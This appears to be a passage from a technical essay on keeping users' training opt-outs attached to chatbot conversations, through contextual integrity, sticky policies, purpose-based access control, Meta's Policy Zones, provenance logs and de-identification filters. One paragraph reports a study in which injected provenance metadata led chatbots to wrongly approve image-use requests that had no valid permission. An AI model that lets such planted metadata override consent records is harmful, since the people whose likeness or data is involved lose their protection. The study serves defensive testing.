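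Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, criticize more broadly how researchers apply the theory to language models. All nine works they examined used laws, privacy rules or people's preferences as a substitute for norms, and none carried out the final ethical evaluation. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, found a similar gap in research on how people use computers, where studies identify flows that people consider appropriate but rarely evaluate them with the full theory.

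The nine works were mostly about whether a model reveals information at the wrong moment, but the criticism also applies to reuse. A provider that surveyed its users and wrote the average rating into a filter would be enforcing a preference. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point and suggest that experts from universities, government and industry then deliberate. Surveys seem to be the only place a provider could start with a practice this new. Having a language model judge each flow instead would be unreliable, because its answer can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers.

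### When consent and norms disagree

Contextual integrity treats consent as one transmission principle among many, although privacy policies generally treat it as decisive. A user can therefore agree to a flow that is still inappropriate. In a 2011 article, Nissenbaum explains that consent is not enough because the usual model of notice and consent assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree, a problem that clearer policies won't fix.

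Clicking a rating button overrides a user's opt-out from training. In *Position*, a paper on privacy risks beyond memorised training data, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call it deceptive to treat that click as consent. They add that choosing between two answers can also override the opt-out.

One could reply that overriding consent is paternalistic, and for someone who knowingly leaves training switched on, that seems right. Contextual integrity gives no reason to refuse her data if she understands the arrangement and the chat exposes nobody else. (Her doctor's name is on the label, and he agreed to nothing.)

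The opposite case is more dangerous because a provider might argue that if public health can justify sharing a patient's data without her agreement, any test it considers beneficial can justify using chats without users' agreement. But a company that offers an opt-out has told users the terms on which it accepts their chats. If it breaks those terms, even for a good cause, people have less reason to be candid, and that harm should also count in judging whether the reuse is acceptable.

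### Inferences drawn later

A provider can also learn things the user never typed. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which analysts feed on simple data to produce more revealing data. For example, the US retailer Target worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that legitimately holding such records entitles them to use whatever they infer from them. She argues that the rule for shopping lists doesn't extend to information about pregnancy just because a statistical method connects the two.

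She doesn't claim that the stricter rule must always apply to the raw data either. An analyst has to judge the inferred information as a new flow. If a chatbot infers high blood pressure from several requests for low-salt recipes, the provider should treat that inference as health information, even though it could reasonably treat each recipe request as ordinary. Derived data therefore needs its own tag in the formal rule. Without one, a summary that mentions the condition would not trigger the rule.

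The theory has more trouble with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as a mouse click or a sensor reading. People have no norms about a click itself. It means something only once software interprets it, perhaps as a sign that the user disliked an answer, and by then the company has already collected it. Nissenbaum accepts that this is a problem for her theory but argues that rival theories only postpone it, because they too must eventually explain why a particular piece of data deserves protection.

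For the medication chat, contextual integrity still supports a fairly definite rule. The provider may use the chat to answer the question and, within limits, to check for abuse. It must not use the chat for training, and may use it for evaluation only if the user has separately agreed. The theory can justify this rule to an engineer, a regulator or the user, but it can't prevent the engineer from copying the chat into a test set and using it.

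## Sticky policies: usage rules that travel with the data

Stopping the engineer requires attaching the rule to the chat she copies and having software check it before she can open the copy. A sticky policy is a set of usage rules bound to the data so that the rules travel with every copy. Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner proposed the idea in 2002 so that people's privacy preferences would move with their personal data, but they offered no strong way of keeping the two together. In *Towards Accountable Management of Identity and Privacy* (2003), Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall at HP Labs used encryption to provide one. Their companion paper, *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (2003), described the enforcement as "strong but not impregnable".

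### How the key exchange works

Pearson and Casassa Mont (2011), in *Sticky Policies*, describe a later version step by step. Besides the user and the service provider, it needs a trust authority, which withholds the decryption key until the provider has met the policy's conditions. A consumer organisation could do this job, or software that the user controls. For the medication chat, the exchange would go like this:

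1. The user's software writes the policy, generates a random key *K* and encrypts the chat with it.
2. The software computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It joins *K* to the hash, encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can read it, and adds the user's digital signature. The provider receives this package along with the policy and the encrypted chat.
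3. The provider can't read the chat yet, so it forwards the policy and the package to the authority.
4. The authority checks the conditions. It may demand a signed promise from the provider, consult a blacklist or test the provider's systems.
5. If the provider passes, the authority sends it *K* and the hash, encrypted so that only the provider can read them. The provider checks the hash against the policy and decrypts the chat.
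6. The authority logs the release and the provider's promises, which gives investigators evidence if the provider breaks them.

The hash in the signed package prevents a provider from swapping in a looser policy, because the new policy's hash would not match. The user can also encrypt parts of the record with different keys, so that her question could be released for a test without the photo of the pharmacy label. Several authorities can hold shares of one key, so that rebuilding it takes, for example, any three of five shares.

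A chatbot makes this harder because the provider has to read each message to answer it, so encryption can protect only the stored copies. The provider could encrypt each chat after answering and make every later job request the key from the authority. If the provider also ran the authority, this would be one more internal control. An independent authority would at least give outsiders a log of which jobs requested which chats, although the log would not cover any copy the chat service made before encryption.

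### A label for the medication chat

The authority needs rules that software can read, and a purpose label can supply them. Suppose the user has refused training but has separately agreed to automated testing until the end of March 2027. Her label might look like this:

```
record:       medication chat, with photo
allow:        answering, abuse monitoring
allow if:     evaluation, when no person reads the chat
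expires:      evaluation permission, 31 March 2027
prohibit:     training
revocation:   check the consent register before each key release
otherwise:    refuse
```

The "allow if" line follows Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, who added conditional uses to the usual lists of allowed and prohibited ones. The authority would answer requests as follows:

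| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning job, January | Refuse | Training is prohibited |
| Replay test graded by software, January | Release the key | The condition is met and the permission is current |
| Replay test graded by contractors, January | Refuse | A person would read the chat |
| Replay test graded by software, April | Refuse | The permission has expired |

If the user withdraws her agreement in February, the authority will refuse the next test. The January test may still have its decrypted copy.

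### When the requester names the purpose

These answers are reliable only if each request states its purpose accurately. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a database that works similarly, but without the encryption. Anyone who wants a record has to declare a purpose, which the database compares with the purposes on the record's label.

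Byun and colleagues arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones above specific ones. A declared purpose *p* passes if it meets both of these conditions:

```
p is an allowed purpose, or lies below one
AND
p is not a prohibited purpose, and lies neither above nor below one
```

Suppose "model improvement" has two branches, "training" and "evaluation", and a label allows model improvement but prohibits training. An evaluation job passes, but a job that declares only "model improvement" fails because that purpose could include training. This is a good rule for a field in which companies often describe their purposes so broadly. However, the company decides how the purposes are arranged in the tree. If it puts "evaluation" under "providing the service", it may run tests on any chat it is allowed to answer.

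The database also uses job roles, which can carry extra conditions, to check whether the requester may claim the purpose. In one example, members of an email marketing team may use customer data for service updates only if that is their assigned task, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. A chatbot provider could assign roles to registered software jobs as well as to employees.

Labels pass down from a category to every record in it, and from a record to its parts, which saves storing millions of identical labels. They don't carry over to separate objects that a record links to. If the chat service stores the pharmacy photo as its own file and the chat only links to it, a label on the chat doesn't protect the photo.

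Tschantz and colleagues object that this method does not explain which purposes belong to which roles, and that someone in the right role can still use the data for something else. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) counts the lack of a defined meaning for purposes among the most serious problems in the field, since software usually treats a purpose such as "evaluation" as a bare identifier.

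### What a log can prove about purpose

The planning definition from Tschantz and colleagues gives those letters some meaning. They describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making choices under uncertainty. It lists the possible states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each action. A purpose is a reward function, which scores how far each action advances that purpose. An action is for the purpose if it belongs to a plan that has no unnecessary steps and maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

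An auditor can then compare two sets of action sequences. *L* contains every sequence that could have produced the log, and *P* contains every sequence that someone planning only for the permitted purpose might carry out. If the sets don't overlap, the auditor has proved that the person broke an only-for rule. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

In Tschantz and colleagues' version of the X-ray example, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis nine times in ten, and the doctor needs the test at his private practice only in the remaining cases. If the log shows that he sent the record after a conclusive X-ray, he broke the rule, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis. After an inconclusive X-ray, a doctor who wanted the best treatment and a doctor who wanted the fee would both send it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance with an only-for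 rule in realistic cases.

A not-for rule is easier to verify. For "not for training", *P* contains everything that someone planning to train might do, so a log that doesn't overlap with *P* proves compliance if the model of the situation is accurate. But reading the chats will usually be in *P*, because building a test set and building a training set both start with reading them. The authority has to decide whether to release the key at that point, before any later step could show which set is being built.

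The survey by Tschantz and colleagues suggests that people care about the reason for an action, which the log leaves out. Of 187 participants, 95% thought a hospital employee had obeyed a treatment-only rule when he shared a record to treat the patient, even though the treatment failed. When he shared it to save money and the treatment happened to work, 71% thought he had broken the rule. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) later extended the definition from actions to the use of information, which is closer to what a chatbot provider promises.

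### After the authority releases the key

Pearson and Casassa Mont concede that once the recipient decrypts the data, "the binding is broken". The January test now holds ordinary text, and its safety depends on the test's own code. If that code writes the chat to a results file or debug log, or an engineer pastes the question into a spreadsheet, the new copy has no label. Pearson and Casassa Mont considered operating systems that keep protecting data after its release, but found that the available ones scaled poorly or made unrealistic demands on the recipient's machines. Other designs track labels through each computation or release keys only to attested programs.

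Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, has to reach every copy. In EnCoRe, a British research project that Pearson and Casassa Mont worked on, a data registry recorded where each person's data had gone, inside and outside the organisation. When someone changed their preferences, the system looked up those places and sent them the change in batches. A job that starts before the next batch arrives will use the old setting, and a copy missing from the registry will never get the new setting. Checking a central consent register before every key release, as in the example label, removes the delay for new requests but can't recall text that a job has already decrypted. Withdrawal also doesn't undo training on that text, as *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out.

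The law can require more than these systems deliver. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection law requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and generally to get fresh consent for a new purpose such as model training. A user might withdraw consent with one click, but the company then has to change rules in many separate systems, which *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (2025) describes as often slow and expensive.

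One record can also fall under several people's rules. The pharmacy label names a doctor who may have his own preferences about how the data is used, and in a group conversation one participant can't legally consent for the others. Usually, a refusal takes precedence. Byun and colleagues let prohibitions override permissions, and Pearson and Casassa Mont let each company in a chain add restrictions to those it received. Byun and colleagues also let a lower-level label override weak labels but not strong ones. A provider could make "no training on health data" a strong label and use a weak label for a default that each user can change.

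"Refusal wins" is a sensible rule for reuse, but it doesn't settle every conflict. For example, a court order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats past their expiry date. A label would need separate fields for keeping a record and using it, so that the company could obey the court without making the chats available for training.

### Labels on AI datasets

Few deployed systems use sticky policies, even though the idea is more than twenty years old. An HP Labs researcher who had worked on them wrote in the 2007 blog post *Identity = Data + Policies* that little had changed in commercial products. Privacy Patterns, an online catalogue of privacy designs, illustrates the approach with policy languages and research proposals.

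Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, is the closest that sticky policies have come to widespread use. More than 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, according to *CroissantMiner* (2026), but those that hosting platforms generate automatically cover only the structure of the files and omit the intended use. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) counts about 8,000 datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face with Responsible AI Licenses, which restrict particular uses. These restrictions are legal terms, and it is up to whoever downloads the data to obey them.

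Croissant has had a place for usage conditions since version 1.1, published in January 2026. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, notes that the standard doesn't specify how software should decide whether to grant a request, or what it should do with a condition it can't evaluate. Two programs could therefore read the same conditions and give opposite answers. Under Chernov's extension, software uses only five kinds of comparison, such as "equals" and "at least", refuses any request whose conditions it can't check, and records what it compared.

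The check took 119 microseconds per decision, plus about 12 to read the rules from a Croissant file. At that speed, a program that stayed running could check 1.3 million conversations, the number in OpenAI's replay study, in about three minutes, excluding any key exchange. Chernov tested the system on a real bioinformatics pipeline, but with only three dataset descriptions. Additional artificial test cases exposed five faults, including a rule that could crash the software instead of producing a refusal.

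Chernov's conditions mostly concern the state of the data, such as whether it has passed quality control. The system cannot identify the requester, and it checks each condition against values supplied with the request. A condition such as "purpose equals evaluation" would therefore pass for any request labeled with that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues found the same weakness in the earlier databases.

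A provider could instead have a language model read the labels. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, tested this with permissions to use a real person's likeness, giving five commercial chatbots an image of the researcher and a record of what the researcher had allowed. With an explicit rule to follow, the chatbots approved none of 540 requests that lacked valid permission. Ren then added a provenance record, which describes where an image came from, to requests with no permission on file. When this record described the image as AI-generated, the chatbots wrongly approved 5 of 30 requests across the original photo and the AI-generated likeness, and 8 of 30 when it also named the requester as the file's copyright holder. They approved none of 30 when the permission record contained an explicit refusal.

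The experiment used one person's likeness, so the rates may not apply to chat records. It still gives a provider reason to mark an opted-out chat "training: refused" instead of leaving the field blank, and to have ordinary code decide whether the chat may be used.

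## Provenance tracking and flow control inside the pipeline

A provider can keep protecting a chat after a job has decrypted it by tracking data inside its own systems. Data lineage is a graph that records where data goes. Each point is a table, log, file or model, and each arrow runs from a source to a sink, the place that received data from it. Information flow control enforces rules on these same flows. Software labels the data, copies the label to anything computed from it, and blocks any step that would send the data somewhere its label forbids.

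If an engineer tried to copy the medication chat into a test set in January, flow control would make the copying job fail. Lineage alone would let the copy go through, and the provider could discover it the next time someone examined the graph.

Meta has described in some detail how it built provenance tracking and flow control. Its engineers had warned in 2021 that the company lacked this kind of control.

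### The Facebook memo

In April 2022, Vice reported on a leaked memo that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team had written the year before. They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. They wrote that Facebook had too little control over how its systems used data to commit to purpose limits such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

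Facebook's engineers wanted "closed form systems", in which a company can list and control every type of data, every use and every output. According to Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*, Facebook had assumed it could solve the problem by attaching lasting policies to the data. The engineers doubted this would satisfy regulators and proposed a single choke point for data entering the advertising systems.

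Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, quotes a leaked Facebook document explaining that certain opted-out data "is used in training but not in ranking or targeting". The advertising models could therefore still learn from people who had opted out. Facebook's engineers expected an efficient way of filtering those people out to take several years to build.

Facebook denied that the memo showed it was breaking the law and said the engineers had not described its existing controls. Its representatives told Vice that an opt-out flag already travelled with data that users had withheld from advertising. The memo may exaggerate the problem, since engineers who want a large budget have a reason to do so. But the representatives conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, which was the engineers' main point.

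### Drawing the map

Meta had to list its data tables, web endpoints and models, record how each was structured, and label what each contained before it could trace any data flows. This took several years because there were millions of them. Companies have traditionally documented lineage by hand in diagrams and spreadsheets, which is impractical for Meta's billions of lines of constantly changing code.

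Meta's software now gathers evidence of data flows in several ways. One tool reads code without running it to find where data could go, which produces some false alarms from code that never runs. Another, called Privacy Probes, samples the data entering and leaving a live web request and compares the two. If a user of Facebook's dating service enters "Buddhist" as her religion and a log entry contains the same word, the match is strong evidence of a flow. If she enters two religions and the log records only the number 2, there is no match, so Meta treats the flow as low-confidence and passes it to human reviewers.

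Chats would often fall into the low-confidence group. For example, the summary "hypertension patient, painkiller query" might share no words with the medication chat.

Meta logs the queries run on its data warehouse, the central store that its analysts and AI teams use, and extracts which tables each query read and wrote. It also reads the configuration of each AI training job, which lists the datasets used to train the model.

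Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) applies this to people's conversations with the Meta AI app through the company's smart glasses. The graph follows an interaction from the web server to a log, then to warehouse tables, and then to training jobs and the saved models they produce. It also covers what the app sends to a language model and what comes back. This is most of the route the medication chat would take. Meta checks permissions at the last step, allowing a training job that uses the protected data to start only if all of its datasets are permitted for that purpose.

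### How Policy Zones works

Meta first tried to enforce purpose limits with "point checks", its term for conditions in the code and lists of who may open each dataset. An access list controls who can read a table but not what they do with the contents, so Meta had to store data for different purposes in separate tables and keep auditing the code as it changed. Data lineage helped engineers find the tables that needed protection, but people still had to audit many of them. These checks could detect a transfer only some time after it happened.

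Policy Zones, Meta's information flow control system, checks each flow as the code runs. Introducing a rule for excluded chats would involve these steps:

1. Engineers identify where the chats enter the company's systems and annotate those sources, perhaps with the label EXCLUDED_CHAT. Automated classifiers help to find them.
2. The lineage graph shows which tables, logs and models receive data from those sources.
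3. Policy Zones runs in logging mode, in which it reports violations but doesn't block them.
4. Engineers deal with each violation. If the use is allowed, they add the label to the destination. If it is forbidden, they cut the flow off. If the job never passes on the restricted data, they record the flow as reclassified, which stops the label from spreading.
5. They switch on enforcement. From then on, Policy Zones also blocks any new code that tries to send the chats outside the zone.

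Logging mode prevents a new rule from breaking products that people rely on. It also lets a company truthfully claim to have flow control on its chats while forbidden uses continue, so an auditor should ask when the company began enforcing each rule.

In the warehouse, the check begins when someone submits a query. Meta's software works out which tables the query reads and writes, and a policy service compares their labels with the purpose of the job. If the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically signed token, which the job includes in its request for the data. The token lets the storage system verify that the read belongs to an approved flow, whereas previously it could identify only the person making the request and the table they wanted to read.

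Most of these labels describe datasets rather than individual users' opt-outs. Policy Zones can handle opt-outs by requiring the job to run a consent check, which tests whether each user has permitted the purpose. For AI training, Policy Zones mainly checks which datasets a job may read and does not inspect individual rows, so protection for one opted-out chat depends on the consent check.

A training job takes on the label of the data it reads and passes that label to the model it produces. Engineers can override the automatic label by hand, or set one through the "model type", which states the business purpose of the model. For example, a spam filter for messages has its own model type and is labelled as containing messaging data.

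Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets. Each day it analyses tens of millions of data flows from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries, and the warehouse performs trillions of consent checks an hour. These figures show that flow control can run in one of the world's largest data systems, so a chatbot provider could hardly argue that its own system is too big for it. However, they measure only the volume of checks, which could be just as high if the list being checked were outdated.

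### What Meta had to redesign

Kirti and Marsala (2024), in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses*, a talk by two Meta engineers, warned that the industry had no well-defined way to translate purpose limits into code. A year later, Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, described three early designs that Meta had to rework:

- passing policies automatically from one service to the next;
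- using a single policy for every privacy requirement;
- running all checks at one choke point in front of the data stores.

The third resembles the 2021 memo's proposal for advertising. Meta's engineering posts explain some of the trouble with the second. When data under several requirements came together in one table, the rules conflicted in ways engineers found hard to resolve. Meta now gives each requirement its own label and its own rules.

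It also abandoned a more expressive policy language that could capture most exceptions, because engineers couldn't work out why the system had blocked them. The current labels are plain names with no hierarchy, and people handle the exceptions through reclassification. This is probably the right choice for a company with thousands of engineers, but someone who read only the rules would miss many of the decisions that determine where data goes.

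The early checks were also too slow for Meta's busiest systems, and a redesign made them ten times more efficient. Connecting Policy Zones to Meta's many systems took years, and a single complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Policy Zones can parse database queries, but it has trouble following data through programs in general-purpose languages, so Meta still keeps some of that data physically separate. This limitation matters for AI development, where much of the work on a test set might happen in a short Python script.

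### How labels combine

A job that combines data from several sources needs a rule for labelling the result. The safe rule is that the output may go only to uses that every input permits:

```
permitted(output) = permitted(input 1) ∩ permitted(input 2) ∩ ...
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items the sets share. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for AI agents, applies the same rule to readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both.

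As an example of purpose limits, suppose an engineer combines the medication chat with two other sources. The user in that chat has refused training but agreed to automated testing. The purpose called "service" means answering users and running the product.

| Source | Permitted uses |
|---|---|
| The medication chat | Service, abuse monitoring, evaluation |
| A licensed guide to drug interactions | Service, evaluation |
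| Example answers bought from a contractor | Service, training |
| A file combining all three | Service |

The chat and the guide can both be used for evaluation, but the contractor's licence doesn't permit it, so the combined file can't be used in a test. The file can't be used for training either, because only the contractor's answers permit that. Adding a fourth source that could be used only for evaluation would leave the file with no lawful use.

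Meta's version of the rule requires restrictions on downstream data to be at least as strict as those on its source. Some systems list what is forbidden instead of what is permitted, so their outputs inherit every restriction on any input.

Ordinary software can sometimes track which inputs affected which parts of the output. If a program copies one column of a table and ignores the rest, the copy needs only that column's label. Nobody can yet do such tracking reliably for a language model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), when data from several sources enters a model together, the only safe assumption is that the output carries all their labels.

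### Label creep

Restrictions that only accumulate eventually cover almost everything, a problem known as label creep. Training shows how quickly this happens. Suppose 1% of the chats in a collection bar training, and each training step uses a random batch of 512 chats. The chance that a batch contains none of the barred chats is

```
0.99^512 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%
```

More than 99% of batches would therefore be barred from training. The model would inherit the restriction from the first restricted batch it trained on, because all its later weights build on that training step.

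A smaller share of barred chats only delays this. If one chat in 10,000 is barred from training, about 95% of batches are clean, but the chance that the first hundred batches are all clean is again about 0.6%, and a real training run has far more than a hundred batches.

The provider therefore has to exclude these chats before mixing. Filtering at the start removes 1% of the collection and leaves the rest available for training. After mixing, the provider must either discard nearly all of its work or declare that the restriction no longer applies.

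Better system design can slow label creep. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk on Meta's system, lists handling different data granularities as one challenge in avoiding it. If only one column of a table is restricted, a label on that column spreads less than a label on the whole table. But in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) ran simulations that varied the number of AI agents, their types and how they were connected, and found that design alone could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness. Training pipelines are a different setting, but the cause is the same, since labels accumulate and nothing removes them.

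One remedy, proposed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, is to replace all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. This could work well for security, where a tiny leak may be tolerable, but it fits a training opt-out badly. Someone would have to decide how much influence a chat could have before it counted as used, and the user who refused training never agreed to any amount.

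The other remedy is to remove labels deliberately. Researchers call this declassification, which *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) defines as a deliberate and controlled expansion of who may access the data. Meta's term is reclassification. Each label has its own list of acceptable grounds, which can include:

- protection by another privacy system that Policy Zones cannot recognise;
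- a privacy-preserving transformation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data barely changes the result;
- routine review by human experts in the subject.

Safeguards outside Policy Zones control decisions to reclassify data, and Meta also restricts who may create, apply or remove a label. An engineer should therefore be unable to remove the label from the medication chat on her own. A monthly count of questions about each drug, with noise added, would be a good candidate for reclassification, but a test set with the names deleted would be a poor one because it would still contain the chats, which could be put to another use.

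The expert review is the hardest part for outsiders to judge, because a strict panel and a lenient one could apply the same published rule and release very different amounts of data.

### What a training pipeline would need

Policy Zones checks data mainly at the dataset level, so a provider would also need records for individual chats to show that a particular chat was not used to train a model.

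Each chat needs an identifier that survives copying, so that a test set built from the abuse-monitoring log still shows which chats it contains. Every dataset then needs a manifest, a list of its records and sources with a hash to reveal later changes. Before a job starts, a gate compares the manifest with the purpose of the job. In a hypothetical case, an engineer has added chats from the abuse-monitoring log to a medical test set:

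```
dataset:       medical replay test, January
records:       48,210 chats, listed by identifier
fingerprint:   hash of the full list
sources:       consented chats (service, abuse monitoring,
                                evaluation, training)
               flagged chats   (service, abuse monitoring)
permits:       service, abuse monitoring
requested:     evaluation
decision:      refuse
signed by:     the job that built the dataset, and the gate
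```

The identifiers let the engineer remove the flagged chats and submit the rest. Without them, she would have to throw the whole set away or argue for an exception.

During training, the provider also has to record which chats the model received. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tests a system that does this to support later deletion. The system writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch, a small group of examples that the hardware processes together, and keeps a separate ordered list of the examples' identifiers. The tests covered models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards. The system needs little storage. For a million microbatches, the fixed records would take 32 megabytes, and the list would add about 4 gigabytes if each microbatch held 512 examples with 8-byte identifiers. But the provider has to keep these records during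 the original run, because it can't reconstruct them afterwards.

Other systems record the steps between datasets and models. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) computes a hash of every dataset and model that enters or leaves a step, signs a record of what the step did, and stores the record in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so a checker can trace a model back to its data. In preliminary tests, which only involved fine-tuning small language models, this added less than 8% to training time. A checker could use the hashes to confirm that a provider had trained on the dataset it registered, but not that every user in that dataset had agreed.

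*yProv4ML* (2025) records the history of a training run in PROV, a standard format for provenance, but leaves the contribution of each example to future work. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) records how every example affected every update of some simple statistical models, but this slows training. Training a spam detector on about 4,600 emails took 273 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for a system that kept no such records. The records also grow with every pass through the data, so this method looks impractical for a large language model. A training opt-out doesn't require this much detail, because a list of identifiers for the chats used in training is enough to show whether a particular chat was included.

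The logs could also support stronger checks, such as cryptographic proofs of training or re-running selected steps, as *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does to test a contractor's records.

### What a gate misses

A gate can examine only the inputs that a job declares or that other software detects. To measure the effect of this limit, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built a gate for AI releases that checks signed results from earlier tests, such as fairness or privacy tests. The gate refuses a release if a result is missing, out of date, signed by the wrong team or based on different data. They tried nine manipulations and faults on it, including editing a failed privacy test to look like a pass.

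A gate that checked little beyond signatures stopped three of the nine cases. The full gate stopped eight and took about 42 microseconds per record, so speed is no obstacle. In the case it missed, someone had changed the definition of the groups in a fairness test. The test's declared inputs didn't include that definition, so the old result still looked valid.

One study analysed 38,083 saved changes in 714 public machine-learning pipelines, which reuse an earlier result if none of its declared inputs has changed. It found that 31% of the pipelines had reused a result at least once after a change to undeclared code or settings. Evaluation was the most exposed stage, with 4.9% of its reused results out of date, compared with 2.8% for training.

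One of the pipelines estimates property values for tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the script that measures how fair the estimates are. The pipeline did not list that script among its inputs, so an ordinary run would have kept the old results. The maintainers added the missing scripts to the list that August, and the problem did not appear in the 141 changes that followed.

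A purpose limit has the same weakness, although public projects may be less careful than a large AI company and most of the omissions were harmless. If an evaluation script opens a file of flagged chats that isn't in its manifest, the gate will still approve the job. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla reduced the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4% by using software to find the code that each stage imports. For user data, it is better to record the files that a job actually reads, as Meta does when it links reads to writes. This method still misses any chat that someone pastes into the script.

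### Trusting the labels

Someone outside the company with all of these signed logs could check that every gate had followed the labels, but not whether the labels were right. If a fault in the settings page marked the medication chat as "consented" on its first day, the chat would pass every gate, and each later record would be properly signed and consistent with the rest. A signature shows only who made a record and that nobody has changed it since. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla state explicitly that their gate relies on an authorised signer to report what it measured.

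Meta has software that checks the accuracy of its annotations, which should catch some honest mistakes. But Meta runs both that software and the classifiers that help find the data. It also writes the rules, which gave users no clear way to opt out of training, according to King and colleagues' 2025 comparison. Even a flawless flow control system will allow training on a chat if company policy allows it.

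An auditor could test the labelling directly at a company that offers an opt-out. She could open several accounts, refuse training, hold some conversations and ask the company to trace them through its logs. This would be a useful, inexpensive check for honest mistakes, but she would still have to trust that the company had shown her every log and copy of the conversations.

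## How restrictions are lost when data is turned into something else

A chat can lose its restrictions when someone removes the names or a model condenses it into one sentence, because the next system handles the result as new data. An auditor tracing the chat through the company's logs will find that it seems to stop there. Flow control would copy the chat's label onto these outputs, so the restriction would end only if somebody decided to lift it or if the system that made the output never recorded its source.

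The table follows the medication chat, whose user has refused training, through eight such changes.

| What the chat becomes | What remains of the user | Should "no training" persist? | Who is likely to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified chat | Her question, drug and dose | Yes | The provider's privacy team |
| Summary or memory | Her condition, in fewer words | Yes | The product team |
| Embedding | The chat's meaning, as numbers | Yes | Engineers building a search index |
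| Safety label | A guess about her, such as "possible drug misuse" | Yes, though a count of flagged chats could lose it | The safety team |
| Reward model | A slight effect on which answers score well | Yes | The training team |
| Synthetic prompt | Her situation, perhaps with altered details | Yes, if the writer or model worked from her chat | Whoever commissions the prompts |
| Evaluation set | The chat itself, plus new answers to it | Yes | The evaluation team |
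| Model weights | Usually a faint influence, occasionally a passage | Yes | Senior management, or a regulator |

When a user's chat is turned into something else, her restrictions on it should nearly always carry over, because she refused a use of the chat and most such changes only make it harder to tell whose chat it was. If a provider removes her name from a chat about her medication and trains on the rest, strangers are less likely to learn what she takes, but the provider has still trained on her chat. Whether the output still lets someone do what she refused is a better test for dropping a restriction than whether the output identifies her.

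### Removing names

Providers treat de-identification as the step that makes reuse acceptable. OpenAI (2025) said that it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before using them to improve models, and that it uses a filter to mask personal information in the training data. It has since released a version of this filter, Privacy Filter, for anyone to download, and uses a fine-tuned version itself.

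*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads a text in one pass and labels each word fragment as one of eight kinds of private detail or as none. The eight kinds are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step joins the fragments into whole names or numbers, which other software can mask.

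The released version of the filter would remove little from the medication chat. It works only on text, and the user's name appears only in the photo of the pharmacy label. Her drug, dose and question would also stay, since none of the eight categories covers health. This is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted to keep context that doesn't point strongly to one person.

The published accuracy figures depend heavily on the kind of text:

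| Test of the released version | Personal text that it masked (recall) | Masked text that was personal (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, with corrected labels | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on similar questions | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Private addresses, with a clue just before them | 41.4% | 98.9% |
| Private addresses, with no clue | 21.4% | 82.1% |

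The low precision on medical and legal questions looks worse than it is, because that benchmark counts only the questioner's own details as personal and so scores masking a doctor's name as an error. The fifth of personal details that were missed is more worrying, although unusual account numbers explain part of it. Fine-tuning fixed most of the problem, so the version OpenAI runs on users' chats may do much better than the released version.

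Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the released filter on 32 benchmarks. The filter detected 85% of the personal details in a general synthetic dataset and 82% in a medical one. Its combined score for precision and recall was close to zero on names in Ukrainian and Farsi, but that test used general text, which the filter was not built for. The kind of text probably accounts for much of the failure, since de Bourcy and colleagues measured recall of about 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic on synthetic personal details.

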